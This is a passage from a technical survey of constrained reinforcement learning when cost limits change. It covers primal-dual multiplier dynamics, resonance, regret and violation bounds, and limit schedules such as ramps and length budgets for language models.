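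In the last row, the designer knows the schedule of limits and the optimal multipliers, and shifts λ by the change in λ* whenever the limit moves. This removes most of the error in the slow case. The shift helps little in the faster case, because the policy still takes time to respond to λ and the integral term keeps reacting to the resulting violation.

If violations matter much more than reward, the agent can always obey the lowest limit in the cycle. In the running example, a constant speed of 0.3 never breaks the limit and earns a reward of 0.255, while perfect tracking would average 0.3175. An advertiser would probably reject this solution because it leaves part of the budget unspent.

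A daily cycle can be close to the natural period. With OmniSafe's default step sizes, a = c = 1 and one policy step per multiplier update, the natural period is about 1,940 updates. At one update per minute, a day has 1,440 updates, and the linear model gives a tracking error of about 2.2 times the limit's movement. With 40 policy steps per multiplier update, the model gives an error of only 0.14 times the movement. Whether a real system would resonate therefore depends on details such as the units of reward and cost, and the designer would have to measure the loop's response before relying on a calculated period.

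### When the cost of an action changes

An advertiser's spending plan varies over the day, and so does the effect of a bid. Baelde points out that the same bid buys a different number of advertisements at 3 a.m. and at 9 p.m. In the model, this is a change in c, which the primal-dual method uses in two places. The policy update uses an estimate of how a change in θ would affect the cost, usually from a learned cost critic. The multiplier update uses only the measured cost.

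The measured cost reflects a change in c immediately. The critic learns from stored experience, so it may respond late or learn only the average over many cycles. Here c_θ is the value that the policy update uses, and c_λ is the value that affects the multiplier. OmniSafe, SafePO and Safety Starter Agents all use a learned critic for the policy and a raw average cost for the multiplier, so the two values can differ by default.

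To see why the difference matters, let x and ℓ again be the distances of θ and λ from their resting values, and define the energy of the oscillation as αx² + ηℓ². It changes at the rate

−2ηαax² + 2ηα(c_λ − c_θ)xℓ.

The first term is friction and never adds energy. If both updates use the same c, the second term is zero, so the energy cannot rise, however strongly or quickly c varies. Baelde proves that the oscillation then dies out in continuous time. With discrete updates, the result also requires a dual step size small enough to keep αc² below roughly 0.37a.

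If the values differ, the second term can add or remove energy. During an oscillation, the product xℓ changes sign four times per cycle, so it varies at twice the natural frequency. If c_λ − c_θ also varies at twice the natural frequency, it can have the same sign as xℓ throughout and keep adding energy, which physicists call parametric resonance. A child can pump a playground swing in the same way, by standing up and crouching twice per swing.

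Let h be the depth of the mismatch as a fraction of the average c. If the true sensitivity varies by 40% in each direction and the critic assumes that it is constant, h is 0.4. When the mismatch varies at twice the natural frequency, the oscillation grows if

h > 4ζ.

The damping ratio ζ is the rate at which free swings shrink divided by their natural frequency. It is approximately (a/2c)/√r, so a fast multiplier tolerates less mismatch. In the running example with r = 4, ζ is 0.25 and the threshold is 1, so a variation of 40% would not make the oscillation grow. With r = 100, the threshold is about 0.2, and the same variation would make it grow.

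Baelde's numerical check used η = 0.001 and α = 0.1, for which the more exact threshold is 0.18. Oscillations shrank with a mismatch of 0.15 and grew with one of 0.20. The oscillations still shrank when c varied by 90% in both updates together. The largest possible mismatch is 2, when the two values vary fully in opposite directions, so to first order the oscillations cannot grow if r is below (a/c)².

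A critic that learns the full variation but responds late also creates a mismatch. For example, if the critic's response time is the period of the variation divided by 2π, the mismatch is about 71% of the variation in c. Irregular traffic is less dangerous than a pure sine wave because only the part of the variation near twice the natural frequency adds energy. Once the variation covers a wide enough range of frequencies, the tolerable mismatch grows roughly with the square root of the bandwidth.

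Projection also limits how large the multiplier grows when the two updates use different values of c. Baelde simulated 200 cycles with c varying by 30%, either in both updates (matched) or only in the multiplier's (mismatched). Without projection, the largest multiplier was 4.7 in the matched case and about 4.5 million in the mismatched case. With projection, the values were 4.2 and 3.9. The matched case also has a large oscillation, because a change in c alters the cost of the current policy, which acts like a moving limit.

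With the mismatch, the policy's average squared distance from its resting value was 14% larger than without it at r = 100, but smaller at r = 10. The linear instability can therefore exist yet cause little additional harm once the multiplier reaches zero.

### Using one estimate for both updates

Baelde recommends using the same cost estimate in both updates. A developer can do this by giving the multiplier update the critic's prediction instead of the measured cost. This removes the source of the resonance without changing the step sizes, but it does not remove the response to a moving limit.

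Any bias in the critic then biases the multiplier. Suppose the limit is 0.3 and the critic underestimates the true cost by 0.02. The multiplier settles when the critic predicts 0.3, so the true cost stays at 0.32, above the limit. If the critic overestimates the cost by the same amount, the true cost settles at 0.28 and the agent earns less reward than the limit allows. The developer can detect a steady bias from the raw cost measurements and shift the target to correct it. This is harder if the bias changes during training.

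Some systems cannot use the critic in this way. For example, if an advertiser must enforce a budget on audited spending, the multiplier has to respond to the audited figure. The designer can instead help the critic follow changing conditions, such as by adding the time of day to its inputs, or can bring the dual step size closer to the policy step size. With a smaller α, the multiplier follows a slow-moving limit less closely.

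A proportional term also raises the threshold because it adds friction. It does not remove the mismatch, so in the linear model it can prevent growth only up to a larger h.

### A test with soft actor-critic

Baelde tested these predictions with the soft actor-critic agent and one-step problem described earlier. The limit is still 0.3, but the cost of an action θ is now c_tθ, where c_t varies around 1 as a sine wave. The standard agent does not observe the wave's phase.

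The critic learns from the last 5,000 interactions, which cover many cycles, so the sensitivity it learns is almost constant, but the ten-step average cost used to update the multiplier follows the variation. This mismatch arises without any artificial change to the critic.

In the main comparison, r was 100 and c_t varied by 40%. The researcher tried five frequencies around twice the natural frequency and trained for 20,000 steps per run. A run counted as locked if the multiplier oscillated at half the frequency of c_t with an amplitude above 0.4. When c_t was constant, the amplitude was typically about 0.16.

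The PID agent in this test had a proportional gain of 1 and no derivative term. The shared-sensitivity agent's critic received the phase of c_t as an additional input, so both updates responded to the same variation. The agent's multiplier still used measured costs, so the test did not examine the bias of an estimate that both updates actually share.

| Agent | Locked runs, all five frequencies | Return at the central frequency |
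|---|---|---|
| Standard | 29 of 50 | 0.227 |
| PID | 2 of 50 | 0.232 |
| Shared sensitivity | 0 of 25 | 0.238 |

When c_t was constant, the standard agent's return was 0.248. At the central frequency, with a period of about 242 steps, all ten of the standard agent's runs locked. Another 50 runs of the shared-sensitivity agent at other settings did not lock either.

The effect of r matched the theory in both of Baelde's comparisons. With a 40% variation at the central frequency, the standard agent locked in all ten runs at r = 100 and in none of ten at r = 10. With an 80% variation, it locked in nine of ten runs at r = 10 at the one frequency predicted to be unstable, and in none of 50 runs at r = 1. The r = 1 result is weaker evidence because the measured policy response was outside the range fixed in advance for a valid prediction.

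#### Why the PID prediction failed

The linear model predicted that the PID agent would still lock, because the agent's proportional term raised the calculated threshold from 0.15 to 0.30, which was below the variation of 0.4. Baelde predicted locking in at least six of ten runs at the central frequency, but the agent locked in none of them.

The likely cause is projection, which clips the multiplier λ at zero and so interferes with the growth of the slower oscillation. At an average action of 0.29, a variation of 40% in c_t moves the cost by about 0.12 in each direction even if the policy does not change. This acts like an oscillating limit and makes λ oscillate at the frequency of c_t. In the linear model, this oscillation has an amplitude of 0.77, but the optimal multiplier averages only 0.70, so λ reaches zero during each cycle. It spent about a quarter of the steps at zero in both the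 standard and the PID runs.

Simulations of the measured loop support this account. Without projection, the simulated PID agent locked in every run. With projection and the direct effect of c_t on cost, it locked in four of ten runs. With projection but without the direct effect, it locked in seven of ten.

However, the explanation is incomplete. In follow-up tests with variations of 30% and 35%, the linear model predicted that 16 of 20 runs would lock at the central frequency, and the simulation with projection predicted 9, but the agent locked in only 2. Projection also made the standard agent lock at some frequencies where the linear model predicted stability. The simulation reproduced this at two frequencies but predicted no locking at a third, where six of ten runs locked. The linear threshold therefore predicts locking poorly when the multiplier regularly reaches zero.

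#### Lower reward without a higher average cost

The average cost stayed within the limit for all three agents at every tested frequency, at 0.002 to 0.040 below 0.3. But the standard agent's return fell by about 8% at the central frequency.

The average cost was low because of projection. Projection repeatedly raises λ, so λ can stay bounded only if the violations average less than zero, meaning that the average cost is below the limit. In the experiments, the gap between the average cost and the limit was largest at the frequencies where λ spent the most time at zero.

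An average cost below the limit doesn't rule out violations within each cycle. If the action stayed at 0.29, a variation of 40% would move the cost between 0.17 and 0.41, well above the limit at its peak. Baelde reports the signed average, in which costs below the limit offset costs above it, rather than the positive violation, which counts only the excess. An operator who monitored only average cost would not see the violations within the cycle or the reason for the lost return.

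Preventing locking recovered only part of the lost return. At the central frequency, the shared-sensitivity agent recovered about half of the loss and the PID agent about a quarter. At the lowest and highest frequencies, the PID agent did slightly better of the two. Even with a shared sensitivity, variation in c_t still drove the multiplier directly.

The agent has a neural network policy, but its task has no sequence of states, so the critic only has to predict an immediate cost. The test also does not show whether the same thresholds would apply to a policy trained with Adam.

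### The unexplained gain sweep

The results on the step-size ratio conflict with the experiment by Stooke and colleagues described earlier, in which a robot's cost oscillations shrank as the dual step size grew. Baelde does not resolve the conflict but conjectures that a larger α moves the natural frequency out of the range in which the improving policy disturbs the cost.

In the running example, with the limit fixed and η at 0.01, suppose the slope of the reward has an added disturbance of ±0.1 with a period of 628 updates. When the dual step size α is 0.001, the cost swings by 0.074 in each direction. The swing reaches 0.100 at α = 0.01, where the natural period is also 628 updates, and then falls to 0.032 at α = 0.04 and 0.011 at α = 0.1. A larger dual step size can therefore reduce oscillation even though it lowers the damping ratio.

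A disturbance with one fixed period cannot explain the whole result, because it would make the cost oscillate at that period for every dual step size α. In the robot experiment, the oscillations also became faster as α grew. The disturbance would need to cover a range of frequencies, so that each α could amplify a different part of that range.

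## Guarantees on regret and violation when constraints vary

Baelde's model predicts how closely an agent follows a limit that moves in a known cycle. By contrast, theorists who study varying constraints allow any pattern of change up to a given total size, and they bound the lost reward and the violation, both summed over training.

### Static regret, dynamic regret and variation budgets

Regret is the total reward of a benchmark minus the agent's. For static regret, the benchmark is the best single policy for the whole run, chosen with hindsight. For dynamic regret, it is the best policy for each episode, so it changes whenever the problem does. If regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes N, the average regret per episode goes to zero.

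When the limit varies, a static benchmark also needs a rule for which policies count as safe. Suppose the limit in the running example is 0.5 in half the episodes and 0.3 in the rest.

| Benchmark | Speed | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy for each limit | 0.5 or 0.3 | 0.315 |
| Best fixed policy that meets both limits | 0.3 | 0.255 |
| Best fixed policy that meets the limit on average | 0.4 | 0.320 |

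The fixed speed of 0.4 earns more reward than perfect tracking because it breaks the tighter limit half the time. An agent with low regret against a speed of 0.3 may still fail to use most of what the looser limit allows.

*Bandits in Flux* (2026) notes, citing earlier work, that no algorithm can guarantee low dynamic regret against arbitrary changes. The bounds therefore include a variation budget B, the total change allowed over training. For each pair of consecutive episodes, B adds up the largest changes in the rewards, costs and transition probabilities at each step, so a lasting change counts only once, when it happens.

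### A new limit as a change in cost

Many of these results assume a fixed limit and a varying cost, but they can also describe a varying limit. Let d₀ be the loosest limit and d_k the limit in episode k. Then J_C ≤ d_k is the same requirement as

J_C + (d₀ − d_k) ≤ d₀.

In an episode of 1,000 steps, lowering the limit from 25 to 15 is equivalent to adding 0.01 to the cost of every step and keeping the limit at 25. This adds 10, the distance the limit moved, to the variation budget. The theorems usually assume that each step costs between 0 and 1, so the designer may have to rescale the costs.

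A changed limit is easier to handle than the general case. The operator announces it, so the agent knows the added constant before it acts. Its estimates of the transitions and the original costs also stay valid. In the general case, the agent must discover each change from new data while its old data become misleading.

### Ding and Lavaei's restarted primal-dual method

Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, include a varying limit directly and assume that the agent knows it. They require a benefit to stay above a minimum. Rewritten for a cost, their algorithm repeats these steps:

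1. At fixed intervals, reset the policy so that every action is equally likely.
2. Make actions more likely if they have a high estimated reward minus λ times cost.
3. Run one episode under the new policy.
4. Replace λ by λ + α(Ĵ_C − d_k − ξλ), kept between zero and a cap. Ĵ_C is the estimated cost return, and ξ is a non-negative constant that shrinks the multiplier.
5. Estimate rewards, costs and transitions again from recent data, with a bonus in favour of actions that the agent has rarely tried.

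The agent must know the variation budget B and a second budget P, which is the total change in the optimal policy from one episode to the next. If only the limit changes, B is zero and P is not. The formula for how often to discard old data then gives an infinite interval, so the agent keeps all its data.

The method also needs one of two further assumptions. The first is that some policy stays below the limit by at least a known margin σ in every episode. The optimal multiplier is then at most H/σ, where H is the number of steps per episode and the reward per step is at most 1. Ding and Lavaei cap λ at 2H/σ and set ξ to zero in this case.

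The alternative is that every limit is feasible, possibly with no margin, and that the agent knows how much the costs and transitions vary between restarts. For an announced change in the limit, that variation is zero. But without a margin, the optimal multiplier may have no upper bound, which is why Ding and Lavaei regularise it. Their bound on regret contains the term

(ηH² + αξ² − ξ) × the sum of λ² over all episodes.

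The ηH² part arises because a larger multiplier causes larger policy steps and so larger errors. If ξ is zero, the term can grow without limit. If ξ slightly exceeds ηH², the term is never positive, however large λ becomes. The shrinkage also limits windup, because under a constant violation v the multiplier stops growing at v/ξ.

With a known margin σ, S states and A actions, regret and violation are both

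Õ(σ⁻¹S^(2/3)A^(1/3)H^(5/2)N^(2/3)(B + P)^(1/3)).

Õ notation omits constants and logarithmic factors. Without the margin, a parameter trades regret against violation. At one end of its range, regret grows as N^(2/3) and violation as N^(5/6), and at the other end both grow as N^(3/4). The regret is dynamic and the violation is signed.

Ding and Lavaei defend the signed measure with the example of an energy system that only has to balance supply and demand in the long run. They also argue that an agent cannot be expected to meet an unknown, changing constraint in every episode. This second argument is weaker when the limit is announced.

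### How Wei and colleagues reach zero signed violation

Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*, estimate the value of each action directly, without a model of the transitions. Their limit is fixed, so a new limit has to enter as an added cost. The algorithm divides training into frames of N^(3/5)/B^(2/3) episodes and works as follows:

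1. At each step, take the action with the highest estimated reward minus λ times cost.
2. Update the estimates for that action, with one bonus for exploration and another for possible changes in the environment.
3. At the end of the frame, raise λ if the average estimated cost was above d − ε and lower it if it was below, with projection at zero.
4. Reset the value estimates and start the next frame.

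With a million episodes and B = 1, a frame lasts about 4,000 episodes, so λ changes only about 250 times. If the limit drops early in a frame, λ does not change until the frame ends.

The small constant ε makes the algorithm aim below the true limit. It shrinks as N^(−1/5), so the planned slack over the whole run grows as N^(4/5). Wei and colleagues choose ε large enough to cover the estimation errors with some slack left over. The time λ takes to grow adds a further violation of about N^(3/5). In a long enough run, the leftover slack exceeds this amount, so the signed violation is zero or less. Early violations still happen, but later episodes below the limit offset them in the total.

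This result comes with a dynamic regret of Õ(H⁴S^(1/2)A^(1/2)B^(1/3)N^(4/5)) and requires a known B and a margin σ in every episode. Even for a problem with one state, two actions, one step and a margin of 0.5, the stated minimum is more than 10³⁸ episodes, though the constants in such proofs are often far larger than necessary. In a grid-world simulation by Wei and colleagues, the algorithm met its constraint while the environment varied, but the two comparison methods did not.

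If B is unknown, a second learning algorithm tries guesses for B, each for a block of N^(5/9) episodes. It favours guesses whose blocks earned high rewards, but gives almost no credit to a block that violated the constraint. The regret then grows as N^(8/9), and the signed violation is still zero for long enough runs.

### What a bound allows just after a change

The earlier two-action problem shows that a bound on totals can give little information about a single change. One action has reward 1 and cost 1, the other has reward 0 and cost 0, and the best policy takes the first action with probability d. Suppose a run lasts a million episodes, and the limit alternates between 0.5 and 0.3 every 100,000 episodes, starting at 0.5. The limit changes nine times, and each change adds 0.4 to P because both action probabilities move by 0.2.

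With all the omitted factors set to 1, Ding and Lavaei's bound is then 10,000 × 3.6^(1/3), or about 15,300, which averages 0.015 per episode. The true bound is larger. An agent that ignores a drop in the limit from 0.5 to 0.3 exceeds the new limit by 0.2 per episode. It could do so for about 15,300 episodes after each of the five tightenings and still satisfy the bound, as long as it met the limit exactly the rest of the time.

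An agent that never reacts can do even better on these measures. If it always takes the costly action with probability 0.4, it exceeds the tight limit by 0.1 in half of the episodes and stays 0.1 below the loose limit in the other half. Its signed violation is therefore zero, and its dynamic regret is also zero because the extra reward under the tight limit cancels the reward lost under the loose one. Its positive violation is 50,000, so it would not satisfy a bound of 15,300 on positive violation.

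*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) shows that positive violation also bounds hidden regret. A policy can earn more than the best compliant policy only when it exceeds the limit, and the extra reward is at most λ* times the excess. In the two-action problem λ* is 1, so a positive violation of 50,000 can hide up to 50,000 of lost reward, which is the amount the agent loses under the loose limit.

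Even a bound on positive violation applies only to the total. It restricts how many episodes can exceed the limit by a given amount, but all of the violation may still occur in the episodes just after a change.

### Bounds without cancellation

Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-Stationary Rewards and Constraints*, bound positive violation. Their basic algorithm has no multiplier:

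1. Estimate the transitions, rewards and costs, with a margin of error for each.
2. Take the highest plausible rewards and the lowest plausible costs.
3. Solve a linear program for the best policy under these values and the limit.
4. Run the policy for one episode and update the estimates.

Static regret and positive violation are both Õ(√N + C), where Õ now also hides factors such as the numbers of states and actions. The corruption C measures how far the average rewards and costs in each episode are from the fixed set of values that fits the run best. Unlike B, C counts a lasting change in every episode it affects. If the limit in the two-action problem drops from 0.5 to 0.3 halfway through a million episodes, and the designer writes the drop as an added cost, C is 200,000. An agent that ignored the drop would have a positive violation of only 100,000, so the bound is too loose to be useful.

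The designer can avoid this by putting the new limit directly into the linear program. The costs have not changed, so C stays at zero, and each new policy can exceed the current limit only by the remaining estimation error. The published theorem assumes a fixed limit, but its argument seems to extend to a changing one, with a positive violation of about √N however often the limit changes. If so, an agent that already has accurate cost estimates does not need a long transition. In a primal-dual method, the delay comes from the time λ and the policy take to adjust. Solving the linear program at every episode is practical only when there are few states and actions.

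When C is unknown, Stradi and colleagues run several copies of the algorithm with different guesses of C and learn which copy to follow. They score each copy by its reward minus a fixed weight times its positive violation. This version requires knowing the margin σ, and they prove that a weight of H/σ is enough to make the best score equal the best reward the limit allows.

The running example shows why a fixed weight can work here when a fixed λ does not. With a weight of 1 on max(0, θ − d), the best speed is d for every limit between 0 and 1. Above the limit, the penalty outweighs any extra reward, and below it, the agent can gain reward by speeding up without penalty. However, the penalty's slope changes suddenly at the limit, which can make a gradient method jump back and forth across it.

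#### Why the bound has to depend on the amount of change

Stradi and colleagues cite a result that Mannor and colleagues proved in 2009. If constraints can change arbitrarily and regret is measured against the best fixed policy that meets the constraints on average, no algorithm can guarantee that both regret and violation grow more slowly than N.

In the running example, suppose the limit is 0.3 in the first half of training and may then stay there or rise to 0.7. The best speed for the first half depends on which happens. If the limit rises, the benchmark drives at 0.5 throughout and earns 0.375 per episode, while an agent that drove at 0.3 and then 0.7 averages 0.355. If the limit stays at 0.3, the benchmark earns 0.255, while an agent that drove at 0.5 in the first half has to slow to 0.1 to bring its signed violation back to zero, and averages 0.235.

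The result matters less to an operator who wants the agent to obey each limit while it is in force. The benchmark that drives at 0.5 breaks the first limit for half of the run, so doing worse than it does not mean the agent has failed.

#### Work from 2025 and 2026

*An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the impossibility result by requiring the benchmark to be safe in every episode. The algorithm's regret and positive violation are both Õ(√N) without a margin σ, even if costs change arbitrarily. But the agent must see the full table of costs after each episode, including the costs of actions it did not take.

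Their multiplier adds up only positive violations, so it never falls, and the penalty weight grows exponentially with the multiplier. In an ordinary Lagrangian, this would make the agent far too cautious. Here, the weight applies only to the excess over the limit, so a high weight does not push the agent further below the limit. The weakness is that regret is measured against the best policy that is always safe. With limits of 0.5 and 0.3 in the running example, that policy drives at 0.3, so an agent could have zero regret without ever using the looser limit.

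*Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues, 2025) bounds positive violation by Õ(√N) only when the costs come from a fixed distribution. For costs that change arbitrarily, it bounds the signed violation and guarantees only a fraction σ/(1 + σ) of the best reward without constraints, where σ is the margin at the worst state and action that a safe policy uses. A margin of 0.25 guarantees about a fifth of that reward. The algorithm normally averages all past costs equally, but gives recent ones more weight when the accumulated violation is too large to be noise.

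Other recent results cover the narrower case of problems without states. *Bandits in Flux* bounds dynamic regret and cumulative violation with an algorithm that does not need to know the amount of change in advance. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) addresses whether regret and positive violation can depend only on how much the constraints change, not on changes in the rewards.

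*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) requires the agent to be safe in every episode, with constraints drawn from a fixed distribution. The agent starts with a policy known to be safe. In the earlier results the paper surveys, the main regret term is inversely proportional to the margin between that policy's cost and the limit. If the policy has a cost of 10 and the limit drops from 25 to 15, the margin shrinks from 15 to 5 and this term triples. If the limit drops below 10, the agent no longer has a known safe policy to start from.

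### Last-iterate convergence

Bounds on total regret and violation apply to the whole sequence of policies, but an operator usually deploys only the final one. An algorithm has last-iterate convergence if that policy approaches the best reward and meets the limit. With average convergence, only the average over the policies has to do this. Individual policies may keep alternating between meeting and violating the limit, so the operator could stop training at one that violates it.

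A changed limit makes average convergence even less useful. Suppose an agent trains for equal periods under a limit of 0.5 and then 0.3, and meets each exactly. A random choice among all its stored policies has an expected cost of 0.4, which exceeds the current limit of 0.3. The operator would have to discard the policies from before the change.

Lu and colleagues prove last-iterate convergence for the entropy-regularised method with a shrinking multiplier described earlier. With one policy update per multiplier update, it needs Õ(1/ε⁵) policy updates to reduce both the reward loss and the violation to order ε. The number falls to Õ(1/ε^3.5) if the first policy is already close to the best one for the initial λ. They compare this with 1/ε¹⁰ for the method of Müller and colleagues, which also avoids assumptions about how widely the agent visits the states.

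More policy training between multiplier updates improves the rate. With m policy updates for each multiplier update, the total is Õ(1/ε^(2 + 3/2^m)), so the exponent is 3.5 for one update, 2.75 for two and 2.375 for three.

Both kinds of regularisation bias the final policy, and more training does not remove the bias. If τ is the weight on entropy and μ is the rate at which λ shrinks, the reward loss includes a term proportional to τ and the violation includes one proportional to μ. In the running example without entropy, the violation settles at μ(1 − d)/(1 + μ). With μ = 0.01, this is 0.005 for a limit of 0.5 and 0.007 for a limit of 0.3. Tighter limits have a larger bias because they need a larger multiplier.

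Reducing the bias takes many more updates, about 3,200 times as many for an error ten times smaller at the 1/ε^3.5 rate. A designer could instead aim slightly below the limit, as Wei and colleagues do, and accept a small loss of reward.

The theorem assumes a fixed limit and a multiplier that starts at zero, so it does not directly cover a change during training. Its requirement of a good initial policy can still be met after a change, because the best policy for a given λ does not depend on the limit d. A policy that matched λ before the change still matches it afterwards. The multiplier adjusts more slowly, because the proof uses a dual step size that shrinks as ε^2.5, or as ε⁴ without the good initial policy. With these settings, a smaller ε gives a more accurate final policy but slower adjustment to each new limit.

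## Changing the limit on purpose during training

A trainer may have good reasons to change the limit during a run. An agent that faces a strict limit from the start may learn to avoid cost by doing nothing, so the trainer may let it learn the task first and tighten the limit later. Or the trainer may start with a strict limit and relax it later, so that the agent causes less harm while it is inexperienced. The requirement may also change partway through, for example when a company decides that its language model should give shorter answers. In all these cases, the trainer can choose when and how fast the limit changes.

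### One jump or a gradual ramp

In the running example, suppose the trainer lowers the limit linearly from 0.5 to 0.3 instead of all at once. The multiplier λ still has to rise by 0.2, so the total signed violation against the moving limit is still 0.2/α, or 5 with α = 0.04. The ramp spreads this violation over a longer time. As with a slowly cycling limit, the cost has to stay slightly above the limit to keep λ rising. On a ramp of 1,000 updates, this gap is 0.005.

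The table compares ramps of different lengths, with η = 0.01, continuous time and exact cost measurements. In the last two columns, the trainer must meet a limit of 0.5 before a deadline and 0.3 after it.

| Ramp length, in updates | Largest excess over moving limit | Lowest cost | Positive violation, moving limit | Positive violation, ramp starts at deadline | Positive violation, ramp ends at deadline |
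|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (jump) | 0.200 | 0.211 | 16.2 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| 100 | 0.112 | 0.225 | 14.5 | 24.5 | 6.9 |
| 324 | 0.035 | 0.285 | 7.0 | 39.4 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.011 | 0.294 | 5.8 | 105.8 | 0.4 |

A ramp of 100 updates is short compared with the natural cycle of 324 updates, so the cost swings almost as far as it does after a jump in the limit. A ramp that lasts a full cycle removes most of the swing.

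A ramp's benefit depends on whether it starts or ends at the deadline. A ramp that starts at the deadline allows the cost to exceed the new limit by 0.1 on average while it lasts, which outweighs the gain from smaller swings. A ramp that ends at the deadline greatly reduces the violation, but the agent earns less reward before the deadline. With a ramp of 324 updates, it loses about 15 units, or 12% of what it would have earned under the old limit.

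A ramp also helps when the limit is relaxed from 0.3 to 0.5. Spreading the change over 324 updates lowers the peak cost from 0.589 to 0.515 and the positive violation from 11.2 to 2.0. The trainer can start this ramp when the looser limit takes effect, because relaxing late reduces only the reward.

Raising the limit in two well-timed steps can remove the swing entirely. After a jump in the limit, the cost overshoots the new limit by 44% of the jump and peaks after 162 updates. If the trainer relaxes the limit from 0.3 to 0.4385, the cost therefore peaks at 0.5. At that moment λ is also 0.5, so if the trainer then raises the limit to 0.5, both variables are already at equilibrium. Crane operators use this method to stop a load without leaving it swinging. The method requires accurate knowledge of the cycle and the damping, which a trainer of a neural network policy rarely has.

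### Learning the task before tightening

Early in training, the multiplier can grow for reasons that have little to do with its final value. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, minimise a cost such as control effort while requiring a minimum reward, so their multiplier weights the reward. A new agent cannot earn the minimum reward, so the multiplier keeps rising until it can. If learning is slow, the multiplier becomes very large and can destabilise the policy. When the limit is on cost instead, the same growth pushes the agent to avoid cost before it has learned to earn any reward.

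Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming*, delayed the multiplier updates instead. They trained a small wheeled robot to reach a target without a map, and counted undesirable moves, such as turning left and then immediately right, as costs. The multipliers started at zero, and the algorithm began updating them only when the robot had succeeded in more than 60% of the last 100 episodes. The dual step size was a tenth of the policy step size, and the cost weights could add up to at most half of the total weight.

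With these changes, the success rate reached about 95%, compared with about 87% for ordinary PPO without constraints, and the undesirable moves almost disappeared. Standard Lagrangian PPO also reduced these moves but did not reach a high success rate. Corsi and colleagues used more than 100 seeds per algorithm, so the differences are unlikely to be due to chance. But they did not test the delayed start separately, so its share of the improvement is unknown.

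Their limits stayed fixed, but delaying the multiplier has the same effect as starting with a very loose limit and then switching abruptly to the real one. The switch happens when λ is zero and the cost is at its unconstrained level, which caused a positive violation of 40.6 in the running example. The low dual step size also prolongs the violation. This matters little in a simulator, where only the final policy counts, but much more on a physical robot.

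### Length budgets for language models

Language models that learn to reason through reinforcement learning often write needlessly long answers. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) limits the average length to a budget of B tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. After each batch, the algorithm adds η(L̄/B − 1) to λ, where L̄ is the batch's average length and η is here the dual step size. It keeps λ between zero and a ceiling.

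Liu and colleagues set the policy's reward to penalise only the part of an answer that exceeds the budget. They found that penalising total length pushed the model towards extremely short answers. *Leash* (2025), which uses a similar multiplier to hold the average length to a fixed target, describes the same problem, since an answer far below the target would receive a large bonus.

Because of this change, the budget enters the policy's reward directly, unlike the limit in the standard method. Suppose λ is 0.3 and a correct answer has 2,000 tokens. Its reward is 1 under a budget of 2,000. If the trainer cuts the budget to 1,000, the answer is 100% over budget and its reward drops to 0.7, even before λ changes.

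The trainer would also have to change the ceiling. Liu and colleagues set it to B/(L_max − B), where B is the token budget and L_max is the longest answer allowed, so that a correct answer never scores below a short wrong one. With a maximum of 4,000 tokens, the ceiling is 1 for a budget of 2,000 and 1/3 for a budget of 1,000. If the trainer cut the budget from 2,000 to 1,000 but left the ceiling at 1, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens could score as low as −2, while a short wrong answer would score 0.

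With a budget of 2,000, the method shortened the average answer of a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 5,176 to 2,462 tokens on four mathematics benchmarks, while average accuracy fell from 51.06% to 50.28%. Part of the reduction came from the maximum length during training, since ordinary reinforcement learning under the same maximum also shortened the average answer, to 3,484 tokens. Each run kept one budget throughout, so these results don't show how the model would react if the budget were cut partway through training.

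*Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) changes the length budget during training. It minimises the budget subject to a minimum level of performance, with the multiplier attached to the performance constraint. The algorithm updates the model, the multiplier and the budget together. While performance is high enough, the multiplier stays small and the budget shrinks. The trainer therefore doesn't have to plan the tightening in advance, but must specify how much accuracy the model may lose.

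### Starting strict and relaxing

In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) observed that stricter limits usually led to smaller bursts of cost early in training. They suggest that an agent under a strict limit quickly learns which actions are extremely unsafe. Their method, Simmer, therefore starts with a strict limit and relaxes it.

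They tested it with PID control on six Safety Gym tasks, with five seeds each. The limit started at 10 and rose by 5 every 200 epochs until it reached 25. The comparison runs also used PID control but kept the limit at 25. The table gives the final return and the average cost per 1,000 steps over the whole run.

| Task | Return, fixed limit | Return, Simmer | Cost, fixed limit | Cost, Simmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
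| Point robot, goal | 26.23 | 25.24 | 25.1 | 17.7 |
| Point robot, buttons | 10.50 | 10.36 | 25.6 | 18.3 |
| Point robot, push | 10.50 | 10.27 | 22.8 | 17.7 |
| Car robot, goal | 27.46 | 23.97 | 25.5 | 17.8 |
| Car robot, buttons | 1.09 | 1.93 | 25.5 | 18.1 |
| Car robot, push | 6.74 | 8.01 | 20.1 | 14.4 |

Sootla and colleagues present the lower cost as an improvement in safety during training, but it mostly reflects the lower limits. The average of 10, 15, 20 and 25 is 17.5, so if the four stages were equally long, an agent that exactly met each limit would have an average cost of 17.5. Five of the six Simmer results are close to this value. The lower cost does not show that the agent broke the limits less often or overshot less after each change. Showing that would require the positive violation against the limit in force, which their table doesn't include.

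The two methods also differ in more than the limit. The Simmer agent observes its remaining cost budget, which starts at the limit and falls with each cost it incurs. Sootla and colleagues tuned the proportional gain separately for each method, using 5 for Simmer and 1 for the fixed limit in the point robot's goal task. They concede that the schedule needs more training data, because the agent in effect learns a series of safe policies.

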